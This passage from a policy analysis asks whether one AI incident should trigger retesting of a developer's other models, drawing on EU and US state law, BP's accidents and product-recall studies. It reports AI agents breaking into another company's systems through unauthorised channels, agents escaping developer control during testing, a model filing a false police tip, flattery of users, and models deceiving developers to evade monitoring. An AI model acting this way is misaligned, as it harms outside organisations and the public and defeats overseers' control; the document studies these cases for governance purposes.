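Birch can rely on Alder for cyberattacks if it also meets the other two conditions. It cannot rely on Alder for manipulation, so the developer has to hire outside evaluators for that risk.

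On 1 September, agents running on Alder break into another company's systems. The developer finds out on 3 September. It must send the AI Office an initial report by 8 September, because the Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. On 10 September it concludes that Alder's cyber risk is no longer acceptable, so Alder stops being a safe reference and the developer has until 10 March to deal with Birch.

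The developer might try to compare Birch with an older model, Cedar, instead. Birch passes on benchmarks because it scored 55, below Cedar's 57. But Birch, unlike Cedar, learned from Alder's answers and may have picked up the behaviour behind the break-in. This known difference could raise the risk, so Cedar is probably not an adequate comparison and Birch needs outside testing.

The result depends heavily on the diagnosis. If the developer decides on 10 September that a badly configured server caused the failure and that Alder's risk is still acceptable, Alder keeps its status and the six-month period does not start. The developer may still have to update Birch's report, but it does not have to give outside evaluators access to the model.

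### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, which they define by the computing power used in training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the line at more than 10^26 operations. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
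- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single event.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

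The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same list. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York amended its act to bring it closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the same clause on deception. The reporting deadlines and recipients differ.

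| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Normal deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
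| Duty to recheck the developer's other models | None | None | None |

Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes New York's 72-hour rule. In Illinois, the reporting period starts when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait to report until its investigation is finished.

These laws affect a developer's other models only indirectly. California requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that covers all its frontier models and describes how the developer responds to incidents. If an incident leads the developer to change the framework materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But it does not have to retest its other models or tell the state which of them share the fault. The Illinois law may have more effect on other models from 2028,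 because auditors must then assess a developer's internal controls as a whole. A good auditor could ask what happened to the other models after an incident.

Even the reporting duty is narrow. California lawmakers limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover it, which the law's author, Scott Wiener, called a mistake. The deception clause comes closest to covering the break-in, since the agents used message channels that OpenAI had not authorised. The state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI to evade its controls and that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

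### Enforcement so far

A violation of SB 53 can cost a large developer up to $1 million, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in breach of its own safety commitments. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

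California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under older, more general laws, claiming unfair competition and public nuisance, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. The state wants court orders and $2,500 per violation, and no court has yet ruled on the claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Because the suit challenges OpenAI's testing in general, an order could cover models that had nothing to do with Hugging Face. General consumer law may therefore cover more of a company's models than the statute written for frontier AI.

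OpenAI has asked for a broader SB 53. In August it proposed that developers be required to monitor frontier models, during training and testing, for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The requirement would apply to a developer's other frontier models even if they had not yet had a safety failure.

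### Models below the threshold

Developers' own safety frameworks also use thresholds. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the September 2025 version, the company assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release and reassesses later versions if they gain meaningful new abilities or perform materially better.

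Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to work similarly. The May 2025 version required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, for example because its training had used four times as much effective computing power. In February 2026 Anthropic switched to publishing a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. This approach is broader because one report can cover a fault that several models share. Still, neither framework is well suited to incidents, because Google reassesses a model mainly when it becomes more capable and Anthropic reassesses risk largely on a schedule.

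Suppose a developer trains three models in the same flawed environment, and they score 70, 58 and 50 on a test of hacking ability. The model that scored 70 breaks into a company, so the developer starts requiring monitoring for every model that scores 60 or more. The other two may have learned the same habit, but the requirement doesn't apply to them. OpenAI's monitoring rule for models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above could leave out older models in this way.

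Thresholds make sense because a weaker model can usually do less damage. But they measure a model's capabilities, and many incidents depend on how it tends to behave. For example, Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, sent the false police tip by filling in a form, which required no dangerous skill.

The state laws have the same gap. California counts the computing power used for a base model towards every model fine-tuned from it, so those variants remain covered, but a small model that the developer trains separately can fall below the computing threshold. In California and Illinois, reporting incidents in such models is "encouraged, but not required". California's lawmakers wanted to exempt smaller companies behind the frontier, but their wording also exempts the largest companies' small models. They acknowledged that models behind the frontier might become dangerous and need further legislation.

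### Should one failure reopen every model?

The case for a duty covering the whole developer is that outsiders cannot see which models share the cause of a failure. OpenAI knew which of its models had set up unauthorised channels in training, and Anthropic knew which of its environments were flawed, but a regulator that receives a report about one model cannot work this out. Developers also tend to stop at the first repair, as OpenAI did with its server in early July.

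The obvious objection is that retesting takes too much time. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations, so retesting eight other models on a single risk would require at least 160 working days of evaluation. Teams could run the tests in parallel, but only if there were enough qualified people.

Delaying new models can also do harm. Suppose a rule had required OpenAI to hold back all its new models until it had fully explained why GPT-4o flattered users. GPT-5, which flattered users much less, might have come out later, leaving people with the more flattering model for longer. Delaying an unrelated product, such as a video generator, might bring no safety benefit.

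The objection about classification is harder to answer. If calling something a serious incident means reviewing every model, staff have a reason to call it a configuration error instead. The Code reduces this problem by counting near misses as grounds for an update and by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But that assurance does not stop others from using what a developer discloses. OpenAI told California's Attorney General that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK, and the state put this in its complaint, which other developers' lawyers will have noticed. California and Illinois exempt incident reports from public records requests, which limits bad publicity but does not stop the state from using the reports in a lawsuit.

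A narrower rule would avoid much of the retesting and delay. After an incident, the developer would have a few weeks to list what the failed model shares with its other models, such as a base model, training environment or server system, and then retest only the models with a relevant link. An image generator with no such link would need only a line in a document and wouldn't be delayed. The list would sometimes be wrong, because developers can't always find the cause of a failure, as with the biased reasoning in Anthropic's models.

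The trigger should be an event, such as a model entering an outside system without permission, so that the developer's choice of label matters less. OpenAI's proposed wording for SB 53 is a reasonable start, but it would not cover a false tip to the police, which breaches no security and exposes no secrets.

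## BP's refinery explosion of 2005 and its drilling operations

Most of what outsiders know about the AI incidents comes from the developers. The oil company BP's accidents are older and much better documented. In March 2005 an explosion at its refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people. In April 2010 a blowout at its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 and caused the largest oil spill in US waters.

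BP's drilling division was separate from the refining division that failed in 2005. BP had promised to apply the lessons of the Texas City explosion to all its operations. Investigators later obtained internal documents and sworn testimony that show how far it kept that promise.

### The overfilled tower

On 23 March 2005, operators at Texas City were restarting a 170-foot tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without draining any, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a 1950s-design vent stack. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. Everyone killed was a contractor working in or near trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the vent system.

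The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) blames much more than the gauge and the stack:

- Cost cutting. BP set targets for budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005, although much of the refinery was in disrepair. The central training staff had shrunk from 28 to eight. In 2002 engineers proposed connecting the vent system to a flare, which burns off vapour safely, but BP chose a cheaper option.
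- The wrong measure of safety. Texas City had a very low injury rate, which managers took as a sign that the plant was safe. Injury rates mostly capture personal safety, such as slips and falls. They reveal little about process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases. The same stack had already had eight serious releases, and neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated them.
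- Weak oversight. Nobody on BP's board of directors was responsible for checking its programmes to prevent major accidents.

BP accepted some of this. A spokesman said the company had believed conditions were improving because the injury rate was falling, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. But he said BP's own investigation had not found past budget decisions to be a critical factor or immediate cause.

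In 2000 BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland had three dangerous accidents in two weeks, and the chief executive told staff that the company would learn from them. The Chemical Safety Board later found that the Texas City refinery had not adopted the relevant lessons. Both sites were refineries, so the boundary between BP's divisions cannot fully explain why it later failed to apply lessons from Texas City to its drilling operations.

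### What BP changed, and where

In August 2005 the Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent review. BP set up a panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) covers safety culture, safety management and corporate oversight at BP's five US refineries. The panel was not asked to examine drilling or the root causes of the explosion. It found serious process safety problems at all five refineries.

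| Change | Where it applied |
|---|---|
| Pledge to eliminate the type of vent system that failed | Plants with that equipment |
| New rules on where to put trailers | Hazardous process areas |
| Audit team to check compliance with safety rules during maintenance | Texas City |
| Independent expert to report each year on the panel's recommendations | US refineries, refining management, senior executives and the board |
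| Operating Management System, a common set of safety requirements | All BP operations, including drilling |

The vent and trailer rules come from a 2007 announcement by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. They were local fixes and were of little use on drilling rigs. The Operating Management System, by contrast, required every operation to identify major hazards, assess the risks and reduce them, and it covered process safety much more thoroughly than the system it replaced.

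BP first announced the new system in 2006, before either report on Texas City came out. A large pipeline leak in Alaska that March may also have contributed to it. But in 2008 the chief executive, Tony Hayward, presented the system to shareholders alongside BP's progress on the panel's recommendations. The explosion therefore seems to have changed BP's rules for drilling, even though the panel had looked only at refineries.

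### Did the new system govern hired rigs?

The rig at Macondo, the Deepwater Horizon, belonged to Transocean, a drilling contractor. This was normal for BP, which owned only one of the drilling rigs it used in the Gulf in early 2010.

On paper, BP's system covered much of the work on such rigs. It applied to BP's well planning and to drilling done for BP. Transocean could keep its own safety system, but BP had to use the contract and a "bridging document" to make the two systems fit together.

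According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), BP did little of this in practice. When it amended the Deepwater Horizon contract in September 2009, it inserted the safety system that the new one had replaced. The amendment also included some process safety requirements, but they would not apply until September 2010, five months after the blowout.

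The bridging document was five pages long. Its main table covered six subjects, five of them about personal safety, such as protective equipment and travel. In February 2010 a BP team found that most of its bridging documents with rig contractors were outdated or poorly understood.

BP also had a procedure for studying the risk of major accidents, and in January 2010 the company named blowouts as one of the two biggest such risks in its Gulf drilling. It rated the Deepwater Horizon as high risk. But BP did not carry out the study for contractors' rigs, which accounted for most of the danger, and the resulting action plans applied only to rigs that BP owned.

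The lesson did reach BP's drilling operations. In May 2008 the leaders of its Gulf drilling group were told, in a presentation prompted partly by the Baker report, that they needed to manage major risks together with contractors. The presentation included a chart for deciding whether BP or the contractor would look after each safeguard. The Chemical Safety Board found little evidence that BP pursued the idea.

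The rollout was also slow. BP announced that the system had reached the Gulf by December 2009, but someone in the drilling group told investigators that it had only just started in 2010. BP began training its Gulf rig supervisors in the system's drilling rules on 14 April 2010, six days before the blowout.

### What went wrong at Macondo

On 20 April the crew was sealing the well so that BP could return to it later. Workers misread a pressure test that indicated the seal was leaking. Oil and gas entered the well, and the crew noticed too late. When the flow reached the rig, they sent it through a separator on board instead of over the side, and the gas exploded.

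Several findings from Texas City recurred in BP's drilling operations. BP still relied heavily on injury rates to measure safety. Its 2009 safety scorecard for the Gulf recorded no deaths and very few injuries, but had no figures for overdue inspections or completed studies of major accident risk. Managers' performance goals had the same gap. The vice president of drilling had targets that helped cut about 10% from the 2009 operating budget, but none for process safety.

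BP had again failed to learn from a warning. On 8 March oil or gas had entered the same well, and the crew had taken more than half an hour to respond. BP's rules required it to file a report in its incident system and investigate the underlying causes. BP did neither, and one of its supervisors later said he hadn't known the rule existed.

The role of cost is less clear at Macondo than at Texas City, where budget cuts had directly reduced training and maintenance. The National Commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill, in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), found that officials at Macondo made a series of decisions that saved BP and its contractors time and money, but did not fully appreciate the risks. This finding fits poor risk assessment better than a deliberate trade of safety for money, though pressure to save can discourage people from looking closely at risks.

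Other failures at Macondo were new. BP's own employees ran the tower at Texas City, whereas three companies made serious mistakes at Macondo. Halliburton, which supplied the cement for the well, went ahead with the cement job although the mixture had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. Transocean's crew did not monitor the well properly. The federal offshore regulator had no meaningful rules for testing cement and none for the pressure test that the crew misread.

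The biggest difference was in BP's policies. In 2005 BP lacked an adequate system for managing process safety. By 2010 it had one that would have met many of the rules the US government introduced after the spill, but it had not applied it at Macondo.

### Which failures the refinery lessons could have prevented

The refinery lessons bear most directly on four of BP's own omissions:

1. The 8 March incident. An investigation could have shown that the crew was slow to recognise oil or gas entering the well, the same weakness that proved fatal six weeks later.
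2. The study of major accident risks with Transocean. Transocean had recorded six cases in the previous year in which gas got into the pipe between the seabed and a rig and forced its contents upwards. Its advice was to treat every warning sign as real and close the well quickly. A joint study could have brought that advice into BP's planning.
3. The Macondo risk register. BP's drilling group was still using a process from 2001 that aimed mainly at efficiency. It rated a loss of control of the well as a "medium" cost risk of $1 million to $3 million, and it required further precautions only if they paid for themselves. The new system would have made BP consider deaths and spills as well.
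4. Last-minute changes. BP and Transocean altered the plan for sealing the well several times without first assessing the hazards. BP had also handled changes badly at Texas City, though investigators there were more concerned with changes to staff, policies and the organisation.

The refinery lessons would have helped less with the cement. No one learned at Texas City how to make a stable mixture for a deep well, and Halliburton already had test results showing that the mixture was unstable. The misread pressure test is an intermediate case, because better training and clearer instructions, both of which Texas City had lacked, might have helped the crew, but the test itself was specific to drilling.

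Applying the lessons of the refinery explosion could have given BP several more chances to prevent the blowout or catch it early. It would not necessarily have stopped the blowout, because each omission was only indirectly connected to what the crew did that night. Investigators also had the benefit of hindsight, which makes some warnings look clearer than they were at the time.

### The central safety function

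In September 2010 BP announced a central Safety and Operational Risk function with authority to intervene in any of the company's technical activities. The function set common standards, audited compliance and placed its own specialists in the operating divisions. Its head reported to the chief executive.

BP had previously made the head of each operation, who also had production and cost targets to meet, responsible for ensuring that its major accident risks were studied. The new function gave people outside the refining and drilling divisions authority over both. Such authority is one of the conditions for spillover, and BP had lacked it in practice.

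The US Navy has used a similar separation of powers since 1963, when it lost the submarine Thresher with 129 people on board. Within 54 days, it created a safety programme called SUBSAFE. According to the National Commission, the managers responsible for a ship's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third group enforces the safety rules. Before SUBSAFE, the Navy lost a submarine to non-combat causes about every three years. By the time of the commission's report, it had lost none certified under the programme, though better technology may explain part of that improvement.

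There is much less evidence for the effect of BP's function. The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) quotes a BP statement saying the Chemical Safety Board had recognised the company's "concrete steps" on safety since the accident. But in 2016 the board wrote that serious problems still left BP vulnerable to another such event, despite improvements in how its directors oversaw safety.

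In 2022 a fire killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, one of the five sites the Baker panel had examined. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects the fire with the Texas City explosion. The central function may have prevented other fires, so this one does not show that it failed. A list of operations the function stopped over a division's objections would be much better evidence of its power than BP's announcement.

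### Was BP worse than other companies?

Two disasters in one company are less telling than they seem. Suppose five major accidents strike at random among ten equally safe companies. The chance that they strike five different companies is:

10/10 × 9/10 × 8/10 × 7/10 × 6/10 = 0.30

There is a 70% chance that at least one company has two or more accidents. Observers would then be tempted to explain what was wrong with that company, even though it was no less safe than the others.

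BP had more than two serious accidents in the decade, counting Grangemouth and the leak in Alaska. That makes bad luck a weaker explanation, but BP was also very large, so it had more places where something could go wrong. The National Commission listed 79 accidents between 1996 and 2009 in which companies lost control of wells in the Gulf. It listed five for BP and five for Apache, another oil company. These counts give no sign that BP stood out, but they do not account for how many wells each company drilled or how difficult the wells were, so they cannot show which companies were safer.

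Other companies had similar weaknesses. A 2012–2013 audit of 11 North Sea rigs, which the Chemical Safety Board cites, found that their bridging documents also left it unclear who was responsible for what. Baker and colleagues wrote that they were "under no illusion" that the problems they found were limited to BP.

ExxonMobil seems to have learned more from its accident than BP did. After its tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, the company introduced a safety system that, according to its chief executive, guides all its employees and contractors. However, the evidence that the system works comes largely from the company itself. A good record is also weak evidence when disasters are rare, as BP's record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent until April 2010.

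BP's accidents therefore do not show that it learned less than its competitors. Its internal documents are more useful because they show how far one lesson spread within the company. BP made it a company-wide rule, and some drilling managers heard how to apply it to contractors, but BP did not write it into the contract for the rig.

### What carries over to AI developers

The closest parallel is in how the companies worked with contractors. Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular both failed to notice that their hacking exercises had a live internet connection. BP and Transocean each had rules for major risks, but neither made sure that anyone followed them at Macondo. In both cases, each organisation had its own safety procedures, but together they left a risk uncovered. A developer that improves its internal rules after an incident therefore also needs to check what its outside testers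 have agreed to do.

A division can also overlook a safety problem found in another, especially if each has its own measure of success. BP's drilling managers could meet their targets without any figures on process safety. Similarly, an AI product team can meet its targets for user approval or test scores without measuring the fault that caused trouble in another team's model.

A review confined to the unit that failed can also leave the company's other operations unexamined, though this mattered less at BP than might be expected. The Baker panel never studied drilling, but BP included drilling in its response. However, the independent expert who followed up the panel's work did not cover drilling. By 2009 BP's US refineries were meeting virtually all their milestones on schedule, but this did not show whether the rigs were keeping up.

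The analogy is weaker for shared parts. A refinery and a drilling rig have almost no equipment in common, so BP had to turn its experience into general rules and teach them to people doing very different work. Two AI models can have the same fault, which increases the danger to sibling models but can also make the repair much faster. OpenAI can require every research job to go through one central control, whereas BP had to retrain supervisors and renegotiate contracts. AI developers also have less time, because a rollout as slow as BP's would miss several generations of models.

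Engineers understood why an overfilled tower could explode and knew that a flare would help. AI developers more often face causal ambiguity, or uncertainty about why a practice works, which Szulanski found to be a barrier to passing the practice on.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI safety depends on organisations and incentives as much as safety in older industries does, and object to treating it mainly as a technical problem. BP's contracts and performance targets support their point about organisations. But better management would not have made the design of the Texas City vent stack safe, so BP also needed to replace the stack.

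Kroll and colleagues also describe the opposite mistake, in which a company relies too much on another product's success. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. The same risk arises when an AI developer skips tests on a new model because an earlier one passed them.

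## Product recalls at car makers and medical device firms

BP is one company, and disasters on that scale are rare, but recalls are common enough to study across many firms. A manufacturer recalls a product when a fault forces it to repair or withdraw units it has already sold. American regulators publish records of recalls, so researchers can compare firms that had large recalls, small recalls or none.

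Two studies come close to measuring how a recall affects a firm's other products, and their results seem to disagree. In one, car makers built slightly better cars after large recalls. In the other, medical device firms took longer to bring out new devices after a recall, with no sign that the extra time made the devices better.

### How the car study measured improvement

Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, followed 27 makes sold in the United States from 1995 to 2011. A make is a brand such as Lexus or Buick, and one company may own several. The data cover 459 make-years, 75 of them without a recall. The main measures were:

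- Recall size: the number of vehicles a make recalled in a year, divided by its sales the year before. A value of 1 means it recalled a full year's worth of cars. The average was 0.88, but the standard deviation was 4.09, so a few recalls were enormous.
- Reliability: the number of problems that owners reported per 100 new cars after 90 days, from an annual survey by the research firm J.D. Power.
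- Injuries from accidents that involved a fault in the vehicle, per million vehicles sold the year before.
- The number of separate recalls in a year.

The researchers matched each year's recalls to reliability in the next year, and to injuries and further recalls in the year after that. They counted recalls from the second half of a year towards the following year, which gave a make between 6 and 18 months to learn from a recall before the reliability survey. They also analyzed year-to-year changes instead of levels, which removes lasting differences between makes.

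The effects on safety were small. When the number of vehicles recalled rose by the equivalent of a full year's sales, injuries later fell by 0.88 per million vehicles sold, from an average of about 70, and the number of recalls fell by 0.065 a year, from an average of 7.3. Both are declines of about 1%.

The effect on reliability takes more untangling. The main estimate is that the same rise in recalls led to 0.68 fewer problems per 100 cars. But the equation also lets the effect vary with the make's reputation, which consumers scored from 0 to 10, and 0.68 is the effect for a make with a score of zero. The average score was 5.11, and each point reduces the effect by 0.106:

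0.684 − 0.106 × 5.11 = 0.142

For a typical make, recalling an extra year's worth of cars was followed by an improvement of about 0.14 problems per 100 cars. A rise in recalls of one standard deviation, roughly four years' worth of sales, corresponds to an improvement of 0.58. Both are small compared with the standard deviation of reliability scores, which was 28 problems.

### Makes whose models shared more

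Kalaignanam and colleagues expected a recall to do more good at makes whose models had more in common. They had no record of which parts each model used, so they counted each make's factories, platforms (the underlying structures of its models), engine sizes and models, and treated lower counts as a sign of more sharing.

As expected, makes with more sharing improved more when recalls rose. With recalls up by one standard deviation, makes at the 75th percentile of sharing improved by 3.19 problems per 100 cars, compared with 2.26 for makes at the 25th percentile.

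Those two figures again assume a reputation score of zero. With an average score, the same equation gives about 0.97 for the high-sharing make and 0.04 for the low-sharing one. So a make with an average reputation gained almost nothing if its models had little in common. A separate check in the study also showed a clear improvement at high sharing and no detectable improvement at low sharing.

This is the best statistical support so far for the idea that a shared cause helps a lesson spread, but it has two weaknesses that compound each other.

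The reliability score is an average across all of a make's new models, including those it never recalled, so it can rise because one model improved. If a make sells five models in equal numbers, a gain of 0.97 could mean that the recalled model improved by 4.85 and the other four did not improve. Kalaignanam and colleagues nevertheless take an improvement in the score as evidence of learning across the whole range.

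If the make has only two models, the same improvement of 4.85 in the recalled one raises the average by 2.4. A make with few models counts as sharing more, and its average would rise more even if the company applied nothing it learned from one model to another.

The researchers partly addressed this. They worried that some of their counts reflected a make's size, so they repeated the analysis without the number of factories, and then without the number of factories or models. Their conclusions held both times. The simple arithmetic is therefore a less likely explanation, although makes with few platforms and engines probably also have few models. Low counts also don't prove sharing, because two models from one factory can have entirely different brakes.

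The fall in injuries is also weaker evidence of learning than it looks. A recall repairs dangerous cars already on the road, which should prevent injuries even if the manufacturer learns nothing. When the researchers added reliability to the equation for injuries, the effect of recalls shrank by only 13%. Most of the fall therefore seems to have a cause that the survey of new cars does not capture, and the repairs are an obvious candidate.

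The study's most important gap here is that it does not test whether a recall at one make improves another make of the same company. Pontiac and Buick, for example, both belonged to General Motors, and they would be much closer to an AI developer's separate model families than two Buick models are.

### Timing new medical devices

Ball, Macher and Stern (2019), in *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response*, could distinguish the recalled product from related products. They used records from 2003 to 2015 from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Firms must submit all but the simplest medical devices to the FDA before selling them. The researchers compared the number of days since a firm's previous submission with the number of recalls the firm had made in the past 24 months, excluding the least serious recalls, such as those for minor labelling errors.

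The FDA assigns every device a product code and a medical specialty. Two coronary stents have the same code. A stent and an artificial heart have different codes but both belong to the cardiovascular specialty, so the study treats them as adjacent products. A dental implant belongs to another specialty.

Most submissions (16,456) were for devices similar to ones already on sale. The average wait for these was 160 days. Ball and colleagues estimated the percentage by which each factor lengthens or shortens the wait, allowing for differences between firms, products and years.

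| Where the firm's earlier recalls were | Average number in 24 months | Extra wait per recall | Extra wait if recalls double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same product | 1.25 | 39.4 days | about 20% |
| Adjacent product | 5.80 | 4.4 days | about 11% |
| Different specialty | 6.31 | 2.0 days | about 5% |

In the third column, the damage looks almost entirely confined to the recalled product, and the researchers describe it that way. The last column, calculated from their coefficients, shows a substantial spillover, with adjacent products suffering about half as much delay as the recalled one for the same percentage rise in recalls. The columns differ because firms had far fewer recalls in any one product than in all the adjacent ones combined, so one extra recall was a much larger percentage increase for the single product.

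The study also covers 191 submissions for riskier devices, which normally need clinical trials. For these devices, one recall in the same product is associated with a delay of 1,351 days, more than twice the average wait of 641 days, but the sample is too small to trust the size of this figure. Recalls in adjacent products had no clear effect on these devices.

Because recalls weren't assigned at random, a common cause such as overstretched engineers might explain both a firm's recalls and its slower launches. Comparing each firm with itself accounts for lasting weaknesses, but not for problems that last only a couple of years. Ball and colleagues also checked whether recent submissions led to recalls, which would reverse the explanation, and found no sign that they did.

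Competitors did the opposite and submitted new devices sooner after another firm's recall, even when the recall was in an adjacent product. For example, Guidant recalled several of its implantable defibrillators in 2005 and did not submit a new one for six years, while its rivals Medtronic and St. Jude Medical submitted theirs in quick succession. A firm that stops to check its other products may therefore lose sales, which gives it a reason not to stop for long.

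### Six weeks or six months

The 2019 paper misstates one of its results. Its text gives the delay from one recall in the same product as 196.9 days, a figure repeated in the discussion as more than six months. In the paper's results table, 196.9 days is the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise, which is about five recalls. One recall corresponds to 39.4 days, or just under six weeks.

The research began as *Failures and Innovation*, a 2018 conference paper, and its later version is called *Product Recalls and New Product Development*. In the later version, the delay from a single recall is up to 43 days, so the two versions agree once the slip is corrected. They differ more on the effect of competitors' recalls. In the 2019 version, a one-standard-deviation rise in rivals' recalls brought submissions forward by 42 days. In the later version, it brought them forward by a little over two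 weeks, and only at publicly traded firms and firms with a broad range of products. No journal version seems to have appeared.

The later version also tests whether firms learned anything, as promised in the 2019 paper. If firms had used the extra weeks to improve their products, longer waits after a recall should have led to better devices. The researchers found no such relationship and concluded that the delays came more from distraction than from learning.

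### Caution and distraction

Outsiders see a later release date whether a firm delays a product out of caution, to look for the fault, or because its engineers are busy repairing something else. The product should come out safer in the first case but no better in the second.

Several details of the device study support distraction as the explanation. The large device firms are organised roughly by medical specialty, so the people who help with a recall usually come from the business unit responsible for related products. An executive told Ball and colleagues that after a recall "everyone works together to recover as quickly as possible". An executive also suggested setting up separate recall teams so that engineers could keep working on new devices.

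But firms also share technology within business units. A stent team that hears about a fault in another cardiovascular device has good reason to check its own work, and that check would cause a delay in the same business unit. The distance between products therefore can't show which explanation is right.

The quality test is better evidence, but it does not rule out learning, because it compares long waits with short ones. If every firm learned something from its recalls, whether it took two weeks or ten, all their later devices would improve and the length of the wait would still not predict their quality. A firm may also learn faster when the fault is easier to understand. Distraction is still the likelier explanation for most of the delay.

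Lawsuits can cause a third kind of delay, in which the firm holds back because of legal risk rather than concern about the product. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, tracked 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020 and examined large groups of lawsuits over a single type of device. These groups of lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. During that time, the defendant's yearly chance of submitting a new device in the same category fell by about 40%, from 37% to roughly 22%.

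Submissions dropped soon after the lawsuits began, stayed low however long the lawsuits went on, and recovered by about the second year after they ended. The firms seem to have been waiting for the lawsuits to end. Lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because the plaintiffs may use the change as evidence that the original was defective. Distraction explains the drop poorly, because the firms' patenting did not slow down and their researchers were apparently still inventing.

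Firms delayed new devices for legal reasons, but the devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones, judging by the share of reports about them that involved deaths or injuries. Submissions did not drop in the firms' other device categories, even technologically similar ones.

AI developers could face the same incentive. If OpenAI redesigned a safeguard across all its models while California was suing over the Hugging Face break-in, the state's lawyers might present the redesign as proof that the old safeguard was inadequate. OpenAI had made most of its changes before the suit, so the incentive may affect its response to the next incident more than it affected its response to this one.

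OpenAI's response to the break-in seems to have involved both caution and distraction. Holding back training runs until they were secure was caution, while the apparent interruption to safety research is closer to distraction. Three kinds of record would help to separate the two in a sibling model:

- What the team did during the delay. New tests for the fault point to caution. An unchanged list of tests and half the usual staff point to distraction.
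- Which models were late. Caution should hold up the models that share the suspected cause, while distraction should hold up whatever the borrowed engineers had been working on.
- How the delayed models behaved afterwards, compared with similar models that the developer did not delay.

### Can both results be true?

The car and device studies measured different things, so they conflict less than they first appear to.

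| | Car makes | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers measured | Problems, injuries and recalls | Days since the last submission |
| When | One to two years after a recall | Recalls in the past 24 months |
| Effect on related products | Average quality rose slightly, mostly where models shared more | New devices came later |
| What is missing | Separate figures for models the make had not recalled | Quality of adjacent products |

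A firm could lose six weeks after a recall and still make better products a year or two later. Neither study measured both the delay and the quality of a product the firm had not recalled.

A study of both safety and delays looks feasible, because the FDA's records link recalls to product codes and include reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions. For a firm that had recalled a heart valve, researchers could check whether its next stents caused fewer problems than those of similar firms, and whether they were also released late. Late stents that were safer would suggest that the firm had been more cautious, but if they were only as safe as the other firms' stents, the delay probably didn't improve safety.

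The car study suggests that products with more in common improve more, and the device study suggests that they also interfere with each other. Both effects are plausible in an AI company with one base model and one safety team. Their relative size could easily differ from that in the two studies, since one repair to a shared resource can affect every model.

### Do customers punish the rest of the range?

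A firm has more reason to check its other products if recalling one reduces sales of the rest. Evidence from toy recalls suggests that those sales may not fall, or may fall no more than other firms' sales do.

In 2007 the US consumer safety regulator issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, mostly because of lead. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, studied toy sales that Christmas. The types of toy involved in the recalls lost more sales than average. But manufacturers that had recalled one type of toy did not see disproportionate losses in their other types.

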